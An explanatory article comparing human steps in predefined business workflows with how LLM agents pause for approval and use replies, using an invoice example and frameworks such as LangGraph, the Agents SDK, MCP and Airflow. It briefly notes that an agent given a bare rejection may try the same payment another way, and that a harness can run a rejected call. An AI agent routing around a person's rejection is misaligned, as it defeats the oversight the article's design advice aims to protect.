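# Human involvement in autonomous LLM agents and in predefined workflows

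## Workflows, agents and what a person's answer changes

Human involvement in automation includes supplying missing facts, judging results, and allowing or forbidding particular actions while software carries out a task. What people's input can change depends on how the software decides what to do next. In a predefined workflow, a designer sets the steps and branches before the process runs, whereas in an agent, a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to respond to text with text) chooses each action as the work proceeds. Companies use both to process invoices, answer customers and handle documents, and both sometimes pause for human input.

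### Fixed steps and chosen steps

Workflows are an older idea than agents. The Workflow Management Coalition, an industry standards body, defined a workflow as the automation of a business process in which documents, information or tasks pass between participants "according to a set of procedural rules". For example, a company's system might send each expense claim to a line manager, and then to the finance director if it exceeds €500.

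Some of the participants in a workflow may be language models. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes a system that finds the customs code for an imported product. It sends every product description through the same six stages in the same order. Most stages call a language model, which may demote a candidate code within a stage. The system is still a workflow because the model cannot skip or add a stage. The engineers fixed the order because the tariff is already structured into chapters, headings and subheadings, so the model does not have to work out the sequence of steps itself.

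An agent works in a loop. The model reads the text in front of it and chooses an action, such as querying a database or changing a file. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model then reads again. The loop continues until the model treats the task as complete or the run hits a limit, so nobody knows the number or order of the steps beforehand. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use, from workflows, which follow predefined code paths. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes agents from workflows by the agent's cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome.

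A language model only produces text, so ordinary software, called the harness, has to do everything else in the loop. According to Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?*, the harness recognises a command in the model's output, checks whether the agent has permission for it, executes it, appends the result to the running history and sends the history back to the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for a harness: a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what the model reads, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's compliance. A fixed pipeline fails the first condition. The fourth matters most for human involvement, because such a control can enforce a person's refusal even if the model does not comply.

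The context is the text that the model reads before each action. It holds the task, the earlier actions and their results, and any messages from people. A person's words can influence the model's choice only while the context contains them or a summary of them, and the context is limited in length. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a coding agent, warns that the harness condenses the conversation when the context fills up, and that detailed early instructions may then be lost.

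Usage of these words is unsettled, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) acknowledges in its glossary. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) applies "agent" to both kinds of system and separates those that execute a given plan from those that formulate one. "Autonomy" is more confusing because it has two meanings. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean choosing how to act, as opposed to automation, which follows fixed rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses it to mean how independently a system acts without human intervention. Only the first sense separates agents from workflows. A monthly payroll run that nobody ever interrupts, for example, has a great deal of autonomy in the second sense but none in the first.

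### Two formulas

A function can describe how a workflow moves on from a point where it consults someone:

next step = d(s, o)

Here s is the current step, o is the answer, and d is the rule that the designer wrote. Each step has a fixed set of possible answers, such as "approve" and "reject". The same answer at the same step always leads to the same place. A process with three such steps and two answers at each has at most eight combinations of answers, so a tester can run every one before the process goes live.

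Some human steps collect data instead of a decision. A clerk may enter any amount, for example, but if the rule only checks whether it exceeds €10,000, o has just two values for the purpose of choosing a route. A language model can also supply o. In the pattern that Anthropic calls routing, a model sorts customer messages into classes such as refund requests and technical questions, and each class goes to its own process. The model can choose only among the existing routes.

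For an agent the corresponding expression is a probability distribution:

next action ~ p(action | goal, history, feedback)

The sign "~" means "is drawn from", and the vertical bar means "given". The goal is the agent's version of the task, the history is the record of earlier actions and results, and the feedback is whatever has just arrived, such as a tool's output or a person's message. The person's message can be any text, and no rule ties a particular message to a particular action.

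Researchers write this in slightly different ways. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) makes the next action depend on the current web page and the path so far, and lets the human step in at any moment. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) deals with robots, but it draws a distinction that also applies to office software. At each step, the agent receives either feedback from a tool or an instruction from the user. Tool feedback reports, perhaps incompletely, what happened in the world, while an instruction revises the task itself. A person's message can therefore change the goal in the formula as well as take the place of the feedback. The message then becomes part of the history, so it affects later actions too.

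The formula includes a probability because an agent given the same input does not always act the same way. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks such as scheduling meetings and searching email, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 across repeated runs, and the details passed to those tools (dates, search terms, wording) scored 0.69. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences in every ten runs on identical inputs. Yagubyan's models date from 2025 or earlier and ran at a setting that allows considerable randomness, so the exact figures may not fit current systems.

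Much of this variation is harmless. In Yagubyan's data, differences in the details did not predict whether a run succeeded, but differences in which tools the agent called did. In the half of the test conditions where tool choice was more consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Consistency of detail was also lower for vague requests (0.52) than for clearly specified ones (0.72). That comparison concerns the opening request, but a precise reply mid-task probably narrows the range of actions in the same way.

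A person's reply to a workflow determines the next step, whereas a reply to an agent makes some actions more likely and others less likely. The person can say what they mean much more freely to an agent, but an instruction such as "do not pay yet" is not guaranteed to work unless the harness enforces it.

### An invoice that does not match its order

In a hypothetical example, a supplier sends an invoice for €14,800 against an order for €12,400. The clerk who handles the account knows that the extra €2,400 is agreed freight, payable only after someone confirms delivery.

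Suppose the firm uses a workflow that compares the two amounts, finds the mismatch and shows the clerk a form with two buttons, "approve" and "reject". Approving sends the supplier €14,800 before anyone has checked that the goods came. Rejecting returns an invoice that the supplier was right to send. The form has no place for what the clerk knows. The clerk would probably leave the form open, ring the warehouse, and press "approve" some days later. The result is then right because the clerk did the missing part outside the workflow.

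The designer can fix this by adding a third button, "approve after delivery", with a branch that waits for the delivery record. The workflow would then handle this invoice and every later one like it in the same way. But somebody has to foresee the case or run into it first, and the next clerk may need to say something the new button doesn't cover, such as that the firm agreed to pay only half the freight.

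Real forms have the same limit. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a published invoice workflow in which a language model extracts the amounts and the vendor's name, and ordinary code then checks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a reviewer, who can approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid, or archive it. "Approve as unpaid" is closest to the clerk's answer, but it leaves out the condition about delivery.

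Now suppose the firm uses an agent whose goal is to settle incoming invoices correctly. Its history contains the invoice, the order and the mismatch, and it receives the clerk's sentence as feedback. That sentence makes the delivery record relevant, so the agent is likely to look it up next. If the record shows that the goods have arrived, the agent schedules a payment of €14,800, even though nobody defined that branch in advance.

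This works only if the agent has a tool for reading delivery records and another for scheduling payments. It also depends on how the model interprets the sentence, which is ambiguous. If the goods have not arrived, the condition could hold back the whole invoice or only the €2,400 of freight. The agent may ask which is meant, or it may pick a reading and pay €12,400 straight away. A button does not create this ambiguity for the software. This difference is consistent with Anthropic's advice to use workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can fix the path beforehand. Anthropic also warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

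### What people supply and who starts the exchange

The clerk's sentence contributes both information ("the difference is agreed freight") and a condition on a permission ("payable only after delivery"). The clerk would be contributing a third kind of input, judgement, by giving the opinion that €2,400 is a fair price for the freight.

Other papers classify human involvement in much the same way. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Human-Agent Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds: providing information or clarification, giving feedback or correcting errors, and taking control. In *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents work with people, clarification acts on the input, feedback on the output, and control on the action. Control here covers more than permission, since it includes the person taking over and doing the task themselves.

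Information, permission and judgement need different checks. A piece of information can be checked against a delivery record, for example. Checking a permission means finding out whether the person had the authority to give it and knew what they were allowing. There may be no record to check a judgement against, and two competent managers may disagree.

It also matters who starts the exchange. A designer can decide months ahead where the process will stop, an agent can decide during the work that it needs to ask, or a person can speak up without being asked. Wu and colleagues let both the agent and the human open each channel, and fix the human's role and responsibilities when they set up the scenario. The table applies these distinctions to the invented firm.

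| | The designer starts it | The agent starts it | The person starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A form requires a delivery date for every invoice | The agent asks whether the condition covers €14,800 or only €2,400 | The clerk mentions that the supplier has changed banks |
| Judgement | Every freight charge above €2,000 goes to a manager, who assesses the price | The agent finds two orders that could fit the invoice and asks which is more plausible | The clerk reads a draft letter to the supplier and calls it too harsh |
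| Permission | No payment above €10,000 leaves without a manager's consent | The agent asks before paying a new supplier, though no rule requires it | The manager forbids all payments to the supplier until further notice |

A workflow easily fits the first column. Even if it consults people only in some cases, as the invoice workflow in Tang and colleagues' study does, the designer wrote the test that selects those cases. It fits the third column only in a limited way. Someone can usually cancel a run, but a remark about the supplier's bank has no effect unless a step exists to receive it. An agent can fit all three columns. In each, the exchange happens only if the party who should start it sees the need, and each can fail in its own way. The designer may not have imagined the case, the agent may be confident and wrong, and the clerk may be away.

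### One product, several points of contact

Each formula describes one point where a person interacts with the software, rather than a whole product, and a single product can contain both kinds of point. Claude Code is an agent, and a user can type a correction while it works. According to Anthropic, the model reads the message once the running tool calls finish and adjusts before its next step. The correction is free text, and its effect is open-ended. In manual mode, the harness also asks the user for permission before any file edit or shell command. This request is a fixed gate, and the user's answer affects the pending action much as it would in a workflow.

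A predefined workflow can also contain an agent. Its form may have a comment box next to the two buttons. If the process merely stores the comment, the clerk's sentence about freight changes nothing. If a later step passes the comment to a language model that writes to the supplier, the sentence changes the letter but not the sequence of steps. If that later step is an agent with access to payments and delivery records, the sentence can have all the effects it had in the invented case, even though a designer fixed the rest of the process. Such steps are fairly common. Planning or agentic execution was the main use of the language model in 999 of the 6,003 public workflows that Tang and colleagues examined.

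In *GraphFlow* (2026), the agent retrieves, writes or edits a workflow diagram and then launches it, after which the diagram determines the order of the steps. A free-text request can therefore change the process before it starts, while a person involved at a step of the running diagram works within an order that is already set.

Products that their makers call agents are often mixtures of this sort. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of the 20 deployed systems it examined closely ran on structured workflows. One of the 16 always runs coverage lookup, medical necessity review and risk identification in that order, and the agent works by itself within each stage. A reviewer's comment could change how such an agent carries out the medical review, but moving risk identification ahead of that review would require changing the workflow.

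## The human step in a predefined workflow

A human step is a point, chosen by the designer, where a workflow waits for a person to supply data or a decision. Business software had such steps long before language models, and two industry standards describe them in detail. One is BPMN, a notation for drawing processes as diagrams that a process engine (the software that runs a workflow) can also execute. In *Business Process Model and Notation, v2.0* (2011), the Object Management Group (OMG) distinguishes two kinds of task for people. In a user task, a person works with the help of software, which tracks the task from start to finish. In a manual task, such as a technician installing a telephone at a customer's home, the engine does not track the work. Only the user task is a human step as defined here, because an engine cannot wait for the result of work it does not track.

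The other standard, WS-HumanTask, covers what happens inside the step, and BPMN lists it as one way to implement a user task. OASIS, a consortium of software companies, published the main text as *Web Services* (2010) and put out a corrected draft for comment in *15-day Public Review for WS-HumanTask v1.1* (2012). The standard is still in use, and IBM (2025) offers the WS-HumanTask life cycle as a setting for user tasks in a current process engine.

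### From trigger to branch

The human step begins when the process reaches it. In one of OASIS's examples, a bank's process collects the data for a mortgage and, if the value exceeds a certain amount, creates an approval task that appears on the approvers' task lists. One of them claims the task, evaluates the data and approves or rejects the mortgage, and the process receives only that result.

OASIS uses an insurance claim as an example. The software first has to find people to handle it. A designer can name individuals or write a query, such as "clerks for the region of this claim", which the software runs against the staff directory when it creates the task. The people it finds are the potential owners, and whoever claims the task becomes its actual owner. The designer can also define excluded owners, who may not take the task even if the query returns their names. A firm could use this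 to stop employees from approving their own claims, which is a simple form of the four-eyes rule. If the query finds nobody, the software still creates the task, and an administrator has to nominate someone.

The potential owners see an entry in their task list with a subject line, such as a request to approve a claim for €8,200 on behalf of a named customer. A longer description can cite the company guideline that applies. Opening the entry brings up a form that displays the claim data chosen by the designer.

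The designer also lists the possible outcomes. For an expense report, OASIS gives "Approve" and "Reject" as typical outcomes. The form may collect other data too, but OASIS treats the outcome as the most important information about how to proceed. Software can show the outcomes as buttons or a drop-down list, so the owner can pick only a listed outcome.

The task moves through a series of states. It starts as Created and becomes Ready when several people could take it. It becomes Reserved once one of them claims it, or straight away if there is only one candidate. It is InProgress when the owner starts work and Completed when the work is done. If the clerk's decision is to reject a claim, the task still ends as Completed, because the clerk has done what the step required. The task is Failed if the work ends in an error. An owner who cannot carry on may release the task to the other candidates,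 delegate it to a colleague or suspend it. They can skip it only if the designer has marked it as skippable.

A task can have one deadline for starting the work and another for finishing it, both counted from when the task is created. In the example, the clerks have three days to start. If they miss that deadline and the claim is for less than 10,000, the software reminds the potential owners, and it also notifies the regional manager if the claim has one of the three highest priorities. If the claim is for 10,000 or more, the software takes the task away from the clerks and assigns it to a specific person, Alan. A missed deadline does not count as an approval or a rejection, so the process keeps waiting for an answer unless the designer has provided another way to end the wait.

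A purchasing example in *Business Process Model and Notation, v2.0* shows how a process uses a person's answer. After the buyer's firm has handled the quotations, a regional manager receives a user task called "Approve Order". The engine selects the manager by the name and country on the order. The manager's answer goes to a gateway, a branching point with two exits. If the manager approves, order handling and shipment handling start in parallel, and somebody in the department later reviews the documents. If not, the process ends. The gateway has no exit for a different answer, such as accepting a smaller order. In the formula for workflows, the gateway is the rule d and the manager's answer is o.

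The software keeps a history throughout. For each event, OASIS's format includes the time, the person, the type of event, the owner before and after it, and the resulting state. For example, if one clerk delegates a claim to another, the history shows both names, so an auditor can tell who was responsible for the claim on any day. The reason for a decision is harder to recover because comments are optional.

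### Which cases reach a person

A workflow can send every case to a person, but most of the saving from automation comes from sending only some. The simplest way to select them is a rule on the data, such as "all invoices above €10,000". A workflow can also use a confidence score, which is a model's or other software's estimate of how likely its own output is to be right, and send cases that score below a threshold to a person.

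In both cases the designer can estimate the workload in advance:

review hours per day = cases per day × share sent to a person × minutes per case ÷ 60

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices a day and sends 8% of them to a person, who spends six minutes on each. That makes 80 invoices and eight hours of review a day, which one full-time employee can finish only by doing nothing else. If the employee has seven hours available, ten invoices are left over each day, and the backlog reaches 200 after twenty working days.

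The eight hours are also an average. If each invoice independently has an 8% chance of going to a person, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 8.6. A day with at least 97 such invoices, nearly ten hours of work, would then occur every month or two. Real daily counts vary more, because invoices tend to bunch at the end of the month and one supplier's new layout can lower the scores of a whole batch.

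Lowering the threshold reduces the work but lets more errors through. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 invoices contain a misread field, and 20 of those are among the 80 with the lowest scores. A reviewer who spots every error then spends 24 minutes per error found. If the firm raises the threshold so that 160 invoices go to a person, and the second 80 contain only five more errors, finding each of those takes 96 minutes. The model gave high confidence scores to the invoices with the last five errors, so the firm would have to review a great many correct invoices to find them.

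These numbers are invented, but they suggest a way to set the threshold. A review is worth its cost if

probability of an error × loss from the error > cost of the review

At €40 an hour, six minutes of review cost €4. If an uncaught error costs €100 on average, the firm should review every invoice with more than a 4% chance of being wrong, which puts the threshold at a score of 0.96. If the error would mean overpaying by €2,400, a 0.17% chance is enough to justify the review, which is a good reason to combine a confidence threshold with a rule on the amount. The calculation assumes that scores match actual accuracy, so that about 96 of every 100 invoices scored at 0.96 are correct. The firm would need to check this against past invoices, and again whenever it changes the model.

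Some workflows use other tests to decide what a person sees, such as the duplicate and database checks in the invoice workflow that Tang and colleagues describe. They point out that such tests catch malformed, duplicate or inconsistent output but do not establish that the extracted fields match the original document. A plausible but wrong amount could pass every test and never reach the reviewer.

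### How common human steps are in public workflows

Most companies keep their workflows private, so it is hard to find out how often designers put a person between a language model and its effects. Tang and colleagues therefore studied workflows from n8n, an open-source platform on which users build workflows by connecting nodes in a visual editor. Many users publish theirs as templates. The researchers collected the templates that contained a language model, removed duplicates and analysed the remaining 6,003.

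Each template is a file that lists the nodes and the connections between them, so a program can trace where a model's output goes without running the workflow. The program first labelled a node as an external action if it might affect another service, for example by sending an email or a chat message. It labelled a node as human control only if the node was of a type made for human approval or contained an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval". Words such as "review" or "confirm" were not enough, because they may simply describe the task.

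The program then followed the connections forward from every language model node, up to six hops, and recorded what lay between the model and any external action it reached. It gave each workflow a single label. If any path included a person, the workflow was labeled human-gated. If none did but at least one path passed through logic, such as a condition or a check of the output's format, the workflow went in the second group. A workflow counted as direct only if all its paths to external actions were direct.

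| Most controlled path from the model to an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a person | 167 | 2.78% |
| Passes workflow logic only | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Direct | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No such path found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model node the program could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

Workflows in the last two rows have no detected action for a person to control. Excluding them raises the share with a human step to 3.9% (167 of 4,268), which is still very low.

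The method misses an approval if the action that follows is more than six hops from the model, and it may miss one that a user has built from ordinary message and waiting nodes. It also cannot detect a person who acts outside the workflow. For example, one template in the study checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, sorts the new messages and saves suggested replies as drafts. Someone presumably reads the drafts before sending them, but no node in the file represents that person.

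The priority rule works in the opposite direction because it counts a workflow as human-gated even if one of its paths has no approval step. The number of workflows in which a person controls every action may therefore be smaller than 167.

Tang and colleagues also inspected 200 workflows by hand and confirmed that the program had classified the paths correctly. Even if this sample was random and contained no missed human steps, the program could have missed them in about 1.5% of the other workflows. That would add roughly 90 workflows to the 167, and the overall share would still be below 5%.

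The bigger uncertainty is whether the templates resemble the workflows that companies run. Many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and a company that adapts one may add an approval before using it on real customers. The files don't record any runs, so they cannot show how often a case reaches a person or whether that person ever rejects anything. The study is therefore good evidence that people who publish n8n templates rarely include an explicit approval, but weak evidence about wider business practice. A missing approval is also not always a fault, because some of the external actions are harmless, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet.

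One of the 167, a template called "Production AI Playbook: Human Oversight", has a more careful design. A user submits a text through a form, and a language model improves it. The workflow then asks for approval by Slack (a workplace chat service) or email. Approved text goes to publication, and rejected text goes to a branch for handling rejections. If the request times out, the workflow escalates it to a manager. A missing answer is therefore a third value of o with its own route, whereas the deadlines in OASIS's example only change who is notified about the task. Tang and colleagues recommend that approval steps handle missing answers this way.

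### Cases the designer did not foresee

A fixed human step lets a manager estimate how many reviewers the firm needs before the workflow goes live, and correct the estimate after a few weeks of data. Everyone can find out who is responsible for a case. The history shows who decided what and when, and the same answer from a reviewer always has the same consequence. These are major advantages for work such as paying invoices, where most cases are alike and somebody may have to account for each decision years later.

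Predefined workflows handle unusual cases poorly. *Case Handling* (van der Aalst, Weske and Grünbauer, 2005) argues that designers face a bad choice. If they keep the process simple, it describes only an idealised version of the work, and people have to work around the system when reality differs. The clerk who left the form open and telephoned the warehouse was doing this. If designers instead try to model every exception, the process becomes too complex to manage and maintain. For example, ten independent exceptions that may each be present or absent give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

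Van der Aalst and colleagues traced the problem to relying on routing alone to move a case forward. Workers see the tasks in their in-tray and have no authority to do anything else. Each task comes with only the information that the designer thought relevant, a restriction the researchers call context tunnelling. They illustrate this with a "blind surgeon", who carries out the steps assigned to an operation and ignores everything else about the patient. In a hospital run like this, a doctor could not order a blood test unless the protocol already included one.

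The standards allow some freedom. Under WS-HumanTask, the owner of a task can add comments and attachments, bring in a colleague, or split the work into unplanned subtasks. These change how people carry out the step, but the process still receives one of the listed outcomes. BPMN also has the event sub-process, which starts when a particular kind of message arrives, whatever the main process is doing. In OMG's travel example, customers can send updated credit card details without being asked, as often as they like, while the booking is under way. But the designer has to anticipate the kind of message, so letting customers change their travel dates would require another event sub-process.

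In case handling, the alternative that van der Aalst and colleagues proposed, the worker sees the whole case and not just one task. The data already present largely determine which activities are available, and workers can enter information as soon as they have it. If someone fills in everything that a later activity requires, that activity is completed automatically. Each activity has three separate roles, for people who may carry it out, skip it, or go back and redo it. Redoing an activity means undoing everything that came after it. To create a point of no return, the designer gives an activity's redo role to "no-one".

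The invoice for €14,800 would be easier to handle in such a system. Suppose the designer has defined the activities "check amount", "confirm delivery" and "pay", made a delivery date mandatory for the second, and provided a remarks field that is always open. The clerk opens the case, accepts the amount and notes that the difference is agreed freight. Payment stays unavailable because the delivery date is missing. When the warehouse enters the date, "confirm delivery" completes and the payment can go ahead. The clerk did not have to leave a form open for days. The designer had to foresee that delivery might matter, but nobody had to foresee the combination of a mismatch and a late delivery. The clerk would again have to work around the system to set the freight off against a credit note from another order if no activity for that existed.

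Letting workers skip and redo activities makes the work less predictable. An estimate of six minutes per case becomes much less reliable, and two clerks may handle the same invoice differently. Workers also need access to more data and enough knowledge to use it well. Case handling therefore suits high-volume routine work less well than insurance claims and tax assessments, where a trained person is in charge of the case anyway. Grünbauer worked for Pallas Athena, which made FLOWer, the case-handling product that the paper uses as its main example.

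BPMN has a similar device for part of a process, called an ad-hoc sub-process. This is a group of activities with no required order, and the people who perform them decide which to do next and how many times. *Business Process Model and Notation, v2.0* gives the example of writing a book chapter, which involves researching the topic, writing, editing, making graphics and organising references. The designer can still impose some constraints, such as requiring an author who generates a graphic to include it in the text later. A completion condition determines when the group is finished. The rest of the process can remain fixed, so a firm could keep its payment approval as it is and leave only the investigation of a disputed invoice open.

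OMG concedes in the standard that monitoring an ad-hoc sub-process is a challenge for an engine, and that people usually handle this kind of work through tools such as email. The standard is also inconsistent on whether engines should be able to run one. Scheithauer (2024), in *Ad-Hoc Sub-Process falsely listed as*, reported that version 2.0.2 lists it among the elements without executable meaning, although a later chapter describes in detail how to execute it. Some vendors do support it, and now also use it to place an agent inside a BPMN process. Whether a person or an agent chooses the next activity, they can choose only from those the designer included. For example, an author can edit a book chapter five times before drawing any graphics, but cannot send it to a lawyer through the process unless legal review is one of the activities.

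## How an agent pauses for a person and uses the reply

An agent's harness has to stop the loop, get a person's answer and put it in the context before the model chooses its next action, because an agent has no gateway to receive the answer.

### One pause, step by step

An agent can pause because the model calls a tool used only to ask the user a question, or because the model proposes an action that the harness does not let it take alone. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, both events call the same function, which the application's developer writes. The run waits until that function returns an answer.

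Suppose the agent handling the €14,800 invoice proposes to schedule the payment, and the firm has marked the payment tool as needing approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in the company's Agents SDK, a similar kit, the harness records the proposed call instead of executing it. The run stops and returns the pending approval with a saved state. The application can store that state in a database and send the clerk a message. When the clerk answers, perhaps the next day, the application loads the state, adds the decision and resumes the same run.

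In simplified pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

```
context = [task]
repeat:
    call = model(context)
    if call is a final answer: return it
    if call is a question, or needs_approval(call):
        save(context, call)
        notify(person, call)
        # the program can shut down here
        reply = wait_for(person)
        context, call = load()
        if reply approves:     result = run(call)
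        if reply edits:        result = run(edited call)
        if reply rejects:      result = "Rejected: " + reason
        if reply is an answer: result = text of the answer
    else:
        result = run(call)
    add call and result to context
```

The last line is the same for every reply. The model receives a rejection in place of a payment confirmation and has to determine its next step from the text.

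Saving the state matters because a person can take a long time to reply. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes an agent that can wait for hours or days without using any computing resources. Anthropic's function can also wait indefinitely, but only while the program keeps running. For longer waits, a developer can defer the decision, so that the program exits and later resumes from the saved session.

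### What each reply adds to the context

LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, supports four replies. The table applies them to the invoice.

| Reply | What the harness does | What the model reads next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Schedules the payment of €14,800 | The payment tool's ordinary result |
| Edit | Schedules the payment with the clerk's changes, such as a later date | The tool's result, which may follow a note that a reviewer replaced the call |
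| Reject | Does not run the payment tool | A message that can include the clerk's reason |
| Respond | Passes on the clerk's answer to a question | The clerk's words, as the result of a successful tool call |

An approval adds the least information. It shows that the payment went through but not why the clerk thought it was right, so it helps the model little with the next invoice.

An edit can confuse the model because the action taken no longer matches the one it requested. LangChain recommends small edits, since a large one may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again. For example, if the clerk cuts the payment to €12,400, the agent might schedule a second payment for the missing €2,400.

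A rejection is most useful when it includes a reason, such as "The goods have not arrived", because the agent then has something to check. In the Agents SDK, if the person gives no reason, the model receives a standard message and may then try to make the same payment another way. LangChain warns against using the "respond" option to refuse an action. If the clerk uses it to answer "not yet" to a proposed payment, the agent's context will show that the payment call succeeded and returned "not yet".

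When the agent asks a question, the model also writes the suggested answers. Anthropic's question tool allows one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options, and the application can add a free-text field. For example, the agent could offer "hold the whole invoice" and "hold only the freight". The model would write these options for this invoice after reading the clerk's ambiguous sentence, even though they look like the buttons in a workflow.

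A tool can also need information from the user. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that connects agents to tools on separate programs called servers. MCP's *Elicitation* (2026) lets a server request data through a form with simple fields, such as text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. The user can accept and submit the data, decline, or cancel by closing the form without choosing. The standard separates declining from cancelling because a server might offer an alternative if the user declines but ask again later if the user cancels.

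Before the July 2026 version of MCP, a server could keep the original call open while it sent a question back. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server now ends the call with a result meaning "input required", and the agent's side collects the answer and repeats the call with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that the standard Python software handles these rounds automatically and returns only the final result. A person's answer can therefore change what a tool does without entering the context, unless the tool's result mentions it. The exchange is much like a human step inside a single tool call, because the tool's developer wrote both the question and the code that handles the answer.

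### Written feedback inside a fixed process

A free-text reply can still lead to a fixed set of next steps. In CrewAI, another agent framework, a developer can list several outcomes, such as "approved", "needs_revision" and "rejected", and let the reviewer type anything. A language model then maps the text to one of the listed outcomes, which determines the next step. The software skips the model if the reviewer types exactly "approved", but not if they type "Approved".

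In the formula for workflows, the model computes o from the person's words, and the designer's rule d stays the same. Suppose the clerk types "fine, but pay only after delivery". The model might choose "approved", which may release the money too early, or "needs_revision", which sends back an invoice that needs no revision. CrewAI describes the routing as reliable because the output format can guarantee that the model picks one of the listed outcomes, but this does not guarantee that it picks the right one. The clerk's original words remain available to later steps, so a careful developer can still use the condition.

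A person's reply at a fixed step can also affect everything the model writes afterwards. In LlamaIndex's *Choose Your Own Adventure Workflow (Human In The Loop)*, a model writes part of a story and suggests some actions, and the reader then types a choice. The program adds the choice to the story so far, which the model reads before writing the next part. The reader cannot change the order of these two steps or add a fourth part to a three-part story.

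Apache Airflow, a platform for scheduling data-processing jobs, applies this approach to reviewing an agent's work. As its *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* explains, the agent first produces a complete output, such as a summary of quarterly sales. A reviewer then approves it, rejects it or requests changes in writing. The agent uses written feedback to produce a new version. By default, the reviewer sees at most five versions, and the task fails if they request changes to the fifth.

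Airflow 3.1 and 3.2 check for an answer every ten seconds by default, and the waiting task occupies a worker slot (capacity for running one task). Eight unanswered reviews could therefore hold up all other jobs at a firm with eight slots. From version 3.3, the waiting task releases its slot, and Airflow schedules it again when the reviewer answers. The review covers only the agent's output, so rejecting the summary does not recall any email the agent sent while preparing it.

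### Running twice and answering late

Resuming is harder than it looks in the pseudocode, because many frameworks do not continue from the exact line where they stopped. According to LangChain, LangGraph restarts the whole node (one step of the program) that contains the pause. If that node emails the warehouse and then asks the clerk for a decision, the warehouse receives a second email once the clerk answers. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node, or to make them safe to repeat.

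Some developers find this awkward. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer describes splitting each node in two as "ceremony forced by the runtime". MCP's newer design has the same problem as LangGraph. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, points out that the server's code restarts from the top on each retry, so developers have to rewrite code that used to pause partway through. By contrast, Langflow's *Human-in-the-Loop* describes a product that resumes from a checkpoint without repeating completed steps.

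LangChain documents a more serious case, in which the harness ignores a rejection. A developer can write a rule that requires approval only for some calls, and the harness evaluates the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires approval, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. Suppose a rule requires approval for payments to suppliers that are missing from the firm's register. If a colleague registers the supplier while the request is pending, the payment would go through even if the clerk then rejected it. The rule therefore has to give the same result for the same call every time.

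The situation can also change while the agent waits. A colleague may pay the invoice by hand on Wednesday, before the clerk approves the €14,800 payment on Thursday. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before doing anything that changes another system. Here, the payment tool should check that the invoice is still unpaid.

Software can detect some late answers. By default, MCP's Python software gives the person ten minutes to answer each round before the exchange has to start over. It also checks whether the question has changed since the person answered, and sends the new version if it has. If the question includes a value that keeps changing, such as a live exchange rate, the server keeps sending new versions until the client stops, by default after ten rounds. When Airflow retries a failed task, it similarly reuses earlier feedback only if the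 agent produces the same output that the reviewer commented on.

The agent may also have changed during the pause. A run paused for two weeks may resume with new instructions or a tool that now requires different data. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* suggests storing a version number with the saved state so that the application can resume old runs with matching code.

### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely for a reply unless the developer adds a time limit. This is safe for a payment, since no money moves without a decision, but the supplier may wait a long time. A developer who sets a limit must also decide what happens when it expires. Temporal's example cancels the proposed action. Airflow makes the task fail, which may trigger an automatic retry. OpenAI recommends that the software refuse a sensitive cybersecurity action if the review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable.

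A reviewer who presses Enter without typing anything sends an empty reply, which is different from not replying. CrewAI lets a developer set a default outcome for empty replies. If that default is "approved", a reviewer can approve by carelessly pressing Enter, so "needs_revision" is usually a safer choice.

Sometimes the software cannot reach a person. Anthropic's question tool is unavailable to subagents, which handle part of a main agent's work. Some MCP clients cannot show questions to the user. In that case, Körbächer recommends that a tool refuse a destructive operation rather than hang or go ahead without asking.

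### How long feedback lasts

A person's reply can apply to one action, to the rest of the task or to every later task. "Don't pay this yet" applies to one payment. "Check delivery before paying any invoice in this batch" applies to the rest of the task, and "never pay freight before delivery" is a standing rule. People do not always say which they mean. "We don't pay freight before delivery" could explain one rejection or state a rule for the whole firm.

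In the Agents SDK, an ordinary approval covers one call. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the person's application can also mark a tool as always approved or always rejected for the rest of the run, and the saved state keeps that decision through later pauses. Always approving a tool is convenient for reading delivery records but risky for payments, because the approval covers the tool and not a particular amount. Anthropic's kit can turn an approval into a permission rule, so that the person isn't asked about matching calls next time.

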